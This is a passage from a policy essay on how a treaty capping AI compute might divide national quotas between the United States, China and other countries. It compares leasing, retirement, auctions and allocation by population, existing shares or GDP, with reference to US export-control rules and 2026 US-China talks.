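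The United States set limits of this kind on other countries in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which it withdrew that May. Most countries outside a group of close allies could import chips with the combined performance of up to roughly 50,000 high-end processors, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This starting limit, a tenth of a unit in the allocation table, was the same for India as for Luxembourg. The rule also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the aim was to keep the country dominant in training frontier models.

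Such limits can push countries towards a rival supplier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule might encourage an alternative set of AI technologies led by China. It singled out Malaysia, India and other countries that had built AI plans around getting more compute. A limit those countries had negotiated themselves would probably cause less resentment, but a state that reached its limit would still have a reason to leave the treaty or hide chips.

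### Leasing for a year

States could be allowed to sell only the right to use their quota for one year, not the quota itself. A seller that regretted the deal could refuse to renew it, and no government could permanently sell its country's quota in a bad year.

Leasing quota for a year at a time would help stop a state from building up a permanent advantage in quota, but it wouldn't protect rivals from a dangerous training run. The state leasing the quota could finish the run within the year and keep the trained model after the lease ended.

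Short leases also make data centres riskier to build. Suppose a company pays $35,000 for a chip that should last five years, and there is a one in ten chance that it will lose its permit after the first year and find no use or buyer for the chip. Losing the permit would then cost it $28,000, so the risk costs it $2,800 on average, more than half the price of a $5,000 permit. Longer leases would reduce this cost but make mistakes last longer. The rivals would also have to bid against each other again whenever leases expired.

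### Retiring quota or buying it centrally

Retirement gives the best result in the auction example because the rivals fear each other's use of the block more than either values its own. If A lost only 15 when B got the block, B's gain of 20 would outweigh the harm and the sale should go ahead. Retiring permits that would otherwise be used for hospital software would probably waste them. Since governments can exaggerate their fears, too many permits would probably be retired under a treaty that let governments demand retirement whenever they felt threatened.

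A state with no use for its quota could also threaten to sell it to one rival to collect money from both. Ukraine's missiles could no longer threaten anyone once they were destroyed, but a country receives new quota every year. The rivals would therefore have to pay every year unless the state also gave up its future quota.

Retiring quota wouldn't work for all the units that population-based shares would put on sale, either. Cancelling 61 units would shrink the cap from 100 units to 39 and still leave the United States with about 4. Retirement makes more sense for small amounts, once each state has enough permits for the chips it already runs.

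An international body could buy all the quota on offer and decide what to resell and what to retire. In the auction example, A and B might each give the body 10, and it could pay the seller 20 and retire the block. Both rivals would do better than in the auction, but the seller would get half as much, so the treaty would have to forbid sales to anyone else. A central buyer could end the bidding war, but it could also hold down the income that population-based shares were meant to give poorer countries.

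Agreeing on who ran the body would be harder. If the body resold permits to the highest bidder, the rivals would bid against each other as before. If it chose the buyers itself, the United States and China would fight over its voting rules. Plan A already has this kind of problem. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments over what to allow. The AI Futures Project replied that its members debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments handle disagreements case by case. A central buyer would have to settle such disagreements regularly, with billions of dollars at stake each time.

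### Renting out compute while keeping the quota

A country could also keep its quota, host the data centres and sell computing services to both rivals. This only works if the treaty counts compute against the quota of the country where it is located. The host could let inspectors in, refuse to allow large training runs and cut off a customer that broke the rules.

Hosting would relax the assumption in Jehiel and colleagues' model that a seller can't write limits on the harm into the contract. Suppose that under hosting the block was worth 15 to B instead of 20, because B had less control, but A's loss fell from 30 to 10. B's use would then leave the two rivals 5 better off in total, instead of 10 worse off.

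Those numbers are invented, and the real reduction in harm might be small. A host may not know what its customers are doing, and it can't take back a model they have already downloaded. B might also worry that A would pay or threaten the host to cut B off.

Renting capacity abroad suits new data centres better than existing ones, because moving installed chips would be slow and expensive. A treaty could let countries sell enough yearly permits to keep existing chips running, up to a limit for each buyer. It could require new capacity beyond that to be located in the country that holds the quota. The United States would then depend on foreign hosts for much of its growth, which it might find harder to accept than paying for permits.

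## Which rule could the United States and China both accept?

American export controls already influence how much compute other countries can get, so the United States would negotiate quotas from a strong position. But it has changed those controls so often that other governments can't be sure how much they would get without a deal.

### Export controls as the alternative to a deal

The closest thing to national compute quotas so far was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. CSIS describes three tiers. Eighteen close allies and chipmaking countries could import chips freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country was limited to about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Companies there that met strict security conditions could apply to build up to about 320,000, and an American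 cloud company could put no more than 7 percent of its compute in any one of these countries. CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier.

India's population-based quota would be about 8.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly 180 times that ceiling. The comparison slightly overstates how restrictive the framework was, because the world had less compute in early 2025 and American companies could have built more in India under their own permits.

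The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025. But most of it stayed on the books until a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In between, officials drafted rules whose conditions would depend on the size of the order. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in March 2026, describes the draft. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from joining a larger cluster. For large orders, foreign countries might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department said it wanted to follow the approach of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the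 United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. Those tiers have not become law, and the November rule is narrower.

The November rule targets the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. These rentals had seemed legal, but the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, now claims they have been illegal since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a small amount of compute (about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk). Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Compute used only to recommend products or videos is exempt.

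The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Exports to about 40 other countries already required them, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). As of December 2026, the rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until mid-January and could still revise it. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

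If the BIS rule stops China from renting compute, China could lose a lot. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks would set the growth of China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the delay keeps growing at that rate, full enforcement would set China back about a year. Some of the effect came early, when Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent shortly before BIS issued the rule.

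The US government may think export controls let it hold China back without giving anything up. But these controls don't slow American companies or prevent a dangerous training run in Texas, so they are a poor substitute for a cap if the government fears such a run.

### What the two governments are discussing

The two governments talk about AI, but they are not close to negotiating quotas. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve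 humans, Bessent says*).

According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi asked at the same summit for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Xi and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in December.

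A treaty dividing the world's compute would therefore need a large change in American policy, perhaps after a serious accident. The rest of this section is about which formula the two governments could agree on after such a change.

### Dividing only the growth by population

An obvious compromise is to let every state keep a quota for the chips it has and divide only the growth of the cap by population. If the cap is *g* times present compute, a state's quota in units is

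q = 100[s + (g − 1)p]

where *s* is its existing share and *p* its population share.

To measure existing shares, negotiators might start with figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report to all 193 member states in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel puts the United States at roughly 75 percent and China at 15 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The calculations below use those shares, which are more favorable to China than the 72 and 10 percent in the allocation table. The population shares remain 4.2 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China.

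| | US quota | US share | China's quota | China's share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 | 75% | 15 | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Cap doubles, growth divided by population | 79.2 | 39.6% | 32 | 16% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Cap quadruples, growth divided by population | 87.6 | 21.9% | 66 | 16.5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Cap doubles, 47% weight on existing shares | 75 | 37.5% | 32 | 16% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Cap quadruples, 21% weight on existing shares | 75 | 18.8% | 66 | 16.6% | 1.1 to 1 |

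The last two rows use a mixed rule with fixed weights, chosen so that the American quota just covers the chips the country has now. Their results are close to the growth formula's because dividing growth among states by population is also a mixed rule, with a weight of 1/*g* on existing shares. That weight is 25 percent when the cap has quadrupled, and it keeps falling as the cap grows. With the allocation table's shares, the American lead would start at 7.2 to 1 and fall to 2.8 to 1 after the cap doubles and 1.4 to 1 after it quadruples.

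Under the growth formula, no American company would have to switch off a chip, but the United States would lose most of its lead. The US government could accept this if it only wanted to keep its present compute, but would probably refuse if it wanted to stay well ahead of China.

We can work out how much a government has to care about its lead before it refuses. Suppose Washington treats each unit that China gains as a loss worth *h* of an American unit. If the cap grows by *G* units, the United States gains 0.042*G* and China 0.17*G*, so Washington is better off than today only if

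0.042G > h × 0.17G

which means *h* has to be less than about 0.25. The size of the cap drops out, and the limit is simply the ratio of the two populations. So if a Chinese unit hurts the United States more than a quarter as much as an American unit helps it, Washington loses from the formula however fast the cap grows.

Washington's *h* is probably above that. Bessent calls American AI companies' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the Diffusion Framework was meant to hold back even friendly countries such as India and Poland.

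Comparing the quota with today's compute also makes the deal look better for the United States than it is. If the world's compute quadrupled without a treaty and the United States kept getting 78 percent of new compute, it would have about 309 units instead of 87.6. Buying permits for the difference would cost about $550 billion a year at $5,000 each, around 1.7 percent of US GDP. The price might be much lower under a cap that allowed so much growth. Still, to accept the deal, Washington would have to believe that the cap made it much safer.

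This formula would also be a problem for China, which would need about 25 million more H100-equivalents to use its 66 units. The United States might accept near-equal quotas if it could keep its export controls, but China would then want the treaty to include a right to buy chips.

### A compromise at other countries' expense

The two powers could divide half of the growth by existing shares and only the other half by population. When the cap had quadrupled, the United States would have about 194 units and China 63, a lead of 3.1 to 1. Washington would then gain from growth as long as *h* stayed below about 2.5.

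Compared with dividing all the growth by population, China would give up only 3 units, because its share of compute is close to its share of people. The United States would gain 106 units, nearly all from the rest of the world, whose combined quota would drop from 246 units to 143. With the allocation table's lower figure for China's compute, China would give up about 10 units and have more reason to object.

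Beijing might object to existing shares because they would give the United States a larger lead than a population rule would. But if China cares mostly about the size of its own quota, a deal negotiated between the two powers alone will tend towards existing shares, since the countries that would lose most wouldn't be at the negotiations.

### Would it help to include robots?

China leads in industrial robots as the United States leads in compute. Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States came second with nearly 38,500, according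 to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), a Greek summary of the same data. That is about 6.4 percent of the year's installations.

The table below uses these installations as existing shares for robots.

| | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by existing shares | 75% | 15% | United States, 5 to 1 |
| Robots by existing shares | 6.4% | 59% | China, 9 to 1 |
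| Either one by population | 4.2% | 17% | China, 4 to 1 |

If the shares counted all working robots rather than new ones, China's lead would be smaller, perhaps 5 to 1, because that lead has grown in recent years.

An American negotiator worried about China's lead in robots might propose dividing them by population, but that rule would also cut the American share from 6.4 to 4.2 percent. The two governments would therefore swap preferred rules between compute and robots only if they care about their leads over each other. If they care about how much they each receive, the United States prefers existing shares for both goods, while China prefers existing shares for robots and slightly prefers population for compute.

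China could accept existing shares more easily if compute and robots were negotiated together. The United States would keep its lead in compute and China its lead in robots, and each country could defend the same rule for both. Dividing both goods by population would leave China ahead in both, which the United States would surely reject.

However, China would be accepting a small compute quota immediately in return for a large robot quota that might be worth nothing for years, and it would have to trust the United States to honour the robot quota later. A compute cap could bind from the first year, while today's robots are mostly factory arms that nobody has proposed to ration soon. Plan A's American robot cap for 2032 is 80 million, 16 times the number of robots in the world now.

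Existing robot shares would at least stay accurate for longer than compute shares. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* reports that the federation expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Compute, by comparison, roughly triples every year. But shares of factory robot arms may be a poor guide to who will make the AI-driven robots of the 2030s.

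China also has a better fallback in robots than in compute. Chinese companies supplied 55 percent of the robots China installed in 2025, so the United States couldn't cut off its supply the way it can with chips. Beijing might reasonably object to paying for a lead that nobody can take away.

Including robots probably makes it easier to agree on a principle but harder to finish the treaty. Including them would make most sense once there were enough robots for a cap to limit them. Before then, the governments could sign a compute treaty that committed them to using the same formula for robots later.

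### Slower convergence

Dividing growth in the cap according to population would make China's quota equal to the American one once the cap reached 5.7 times present compute. That would take about 15 months if the cap quadrupled every year, and about two and a half years if it doubled every year.

A timetable could slow this down, for example by reducing the weight on existing shares in equal steps from 100 percent to zero over ten years, as in the climate proposal Contraction and Convergence. The American quota would be 4 times China's after two years and 2.5 times after five, and China's would become the larger early in the ninth year. If the cap doubled every year, the American quota would grow in each of the first nine years and fall by about a quarter in the tenth. If the cap quadrupled every year, the American quota would never fall.

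Washington would find this easier to accept than a sudden change, but China would have to wait for most of its benefit. A country that waits ten years for its share of carbon emissions can still use it to burn fuel, but eight years of leading in AI might give the United States an advantage that later quotas couldn't undo. The United States could also leave the treaty in the seventh year, after getting most of the benefits. A shorter timetable would reduce that risk for China but give Washington less reason to sign.

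Negotiators could also tie the weights to the size of the cap instead of to fixed dates. The United States would then keep its larger share for longer if compute grew more slowly than expected, and neither side would have to forecast that growth.

### Shares of world output

Governments could divide the cap by GDP, which already helps determine contributions to the UN and voting power at the IMF. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26 percent of world output and China about 17 percent. After adjusting for local prices, the US share is about 15 percent and China's about 20 percent. The table compares GDP shares with the other formulas once the cap has quadrupled to 400 units.

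| | United States | China | Everyone else | US units per Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 300 | 60 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Growth divided half by existing shares, half by population | 194 | 63 | 143 | 3.1 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 104 | 68 | 228 | 1.5 |
| Growth divided by population | 88 | 66 | 246 | 1.3 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 60 | 80 | 260 | 0.8 |
| Population | 17 | 68 | 315 | 0.2 |

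China would receive between 60 and 80 units under every formula, while the United States would receive between 17 and 300. Compared with dividing quotas by population, dividing them by GDP at market rates would give China the same quota and the United States one six times as large. That American quota would also cover all the chips the United States has now once the cap reached about three times present compute.

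The United States and China would dispute which exchange rate to use, since the choice determines which of them gets more. The IMF's quota formula gives market rates a weight of 60 percent and local prices 40 percent, which suggests that governments can settle such an argument. With those weights, the United States would get about 86 units and China about 73.

GDP is also a better guide than population to how much a country can earn from compute. But if AI drives economic growth, countries with more compute will have faster-growing GDP, and a formula that used up-to-date figures would give them larger quotas every year. The formula would then work much like one based on existing shares, with a delay. Using GDP from a fixed date before the treaty would avoid this. Poorer countries would still get less than under a population rule. India, for example, has nearly 18 percent of the world's people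 but produces only about 3.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates, or 8 percent after adjusting for prices.

### One auction and a shared income

If permits were sold in one worldwide auction, governments would have to agree only on how to divide the revenue. At $5,000 a permit, with the cap set at present compute, that would be $250 billion a year. The table shows what each group would gain or lose if its companies kept using their current share of the total (75, 15 and 10 percent).

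| How governments divide the revenue | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| By existing shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half by existing shares, half by population | −$89 billion | +$2.5 billion | +$86 billion |
| By population | −$177 billion | +$5 billion | +$172 billion |

An auction would let American companies keep their lead if they were willing to pay for it, which suits a government that cares more about compute than money. Money is also easier to split than strategic advantage, so the two sides could agree to divide the auction revenue by a weighted mix of existing shares and population, without anyone losing a data centre.

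China's share of the auction revenue, five billion dollars a year, would matter little to an economy of its size, and Beijing would see American companies winning most of the permits. It would probably want a guaranteed minimum of compute. A treaty could give each state permits for the chips it already runs and auction permits only for growth. But if the treaty divided the revenue by population, this would cost the United States exactly as much as dividing the new permits by population and leaving it to buy the extra ones it needed.

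Under the population version, Congress would also see the payment every year, and opponents could point to a single number. Existing shares would give American companies the same advantage without it ever appearing in a budget.

### Countries outside the two powers

Countries other than the United States and China have about 10 percent of compute, by the UN panel's figures, and nearly 79 percent of the world's people. They would gain most from population-based shares, but few of them have the power to insist on them.

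Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would gain little from quotas based on population, because together they have only a little over 1 percent of the world's people. But they have the most leverage, since they make chips or the machines needed to produce them, and a cap would be hard to enforce without their help. All three were in the Diffusion Framework's top tier, and the Netherlands has since joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, while Taiwan has endorsed its principles, as Tanner and colleagues report. They would probably use their influence to protect their chip sales and their own access to compute.

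Malaysia's leverage comes from the data centres it could host outside the treaty. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But Malaysia needs imported chips to fill these data centres, and the November rule gives Washington more control over those chips. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. If these measures work well, the two powers will have less need for Malaysia's agreement.

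India could more credibly refuse, because it has a large market and many engineers, and because a treaty that excluded nearly a fifth of humanity would look illegitimate. If the cap quadrupled, India would receive about 55 units if all the growth were allocated by population, 32 if half of it were, and 8 under existing shares. It could accept much less than a pure population rule would give it and still do far better than under existing shares.

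Acting together would help middle-tier countries. CSIS suggests that they might respond to American controls by building a modest set of their own AI technologies, partly on open-source models, instead of choosing between Washington and Beijing. Together, they could refuse to host data centres for either power or to recognise a cap that the two had agreed alone. But their interests would differ. Brazil and India want room to build, while a country with little electricity might prefer cash.

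The United Nations gives these countries a place to make their case but little power. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. In the consultations beforehand, governments prioritized building their own capacity, while most other groups prioritized safety. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and that the scientific panel's chairs declined to recommend policies.

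China may be these countries' most useful ally, since a population rule would erase the American lead without taking any compute from China. It is already courting them through its World AI Cooperation Organization. But China could also use their demands to get better terms for itself, such as the right to buy American chips, and then stop supporting those demands.
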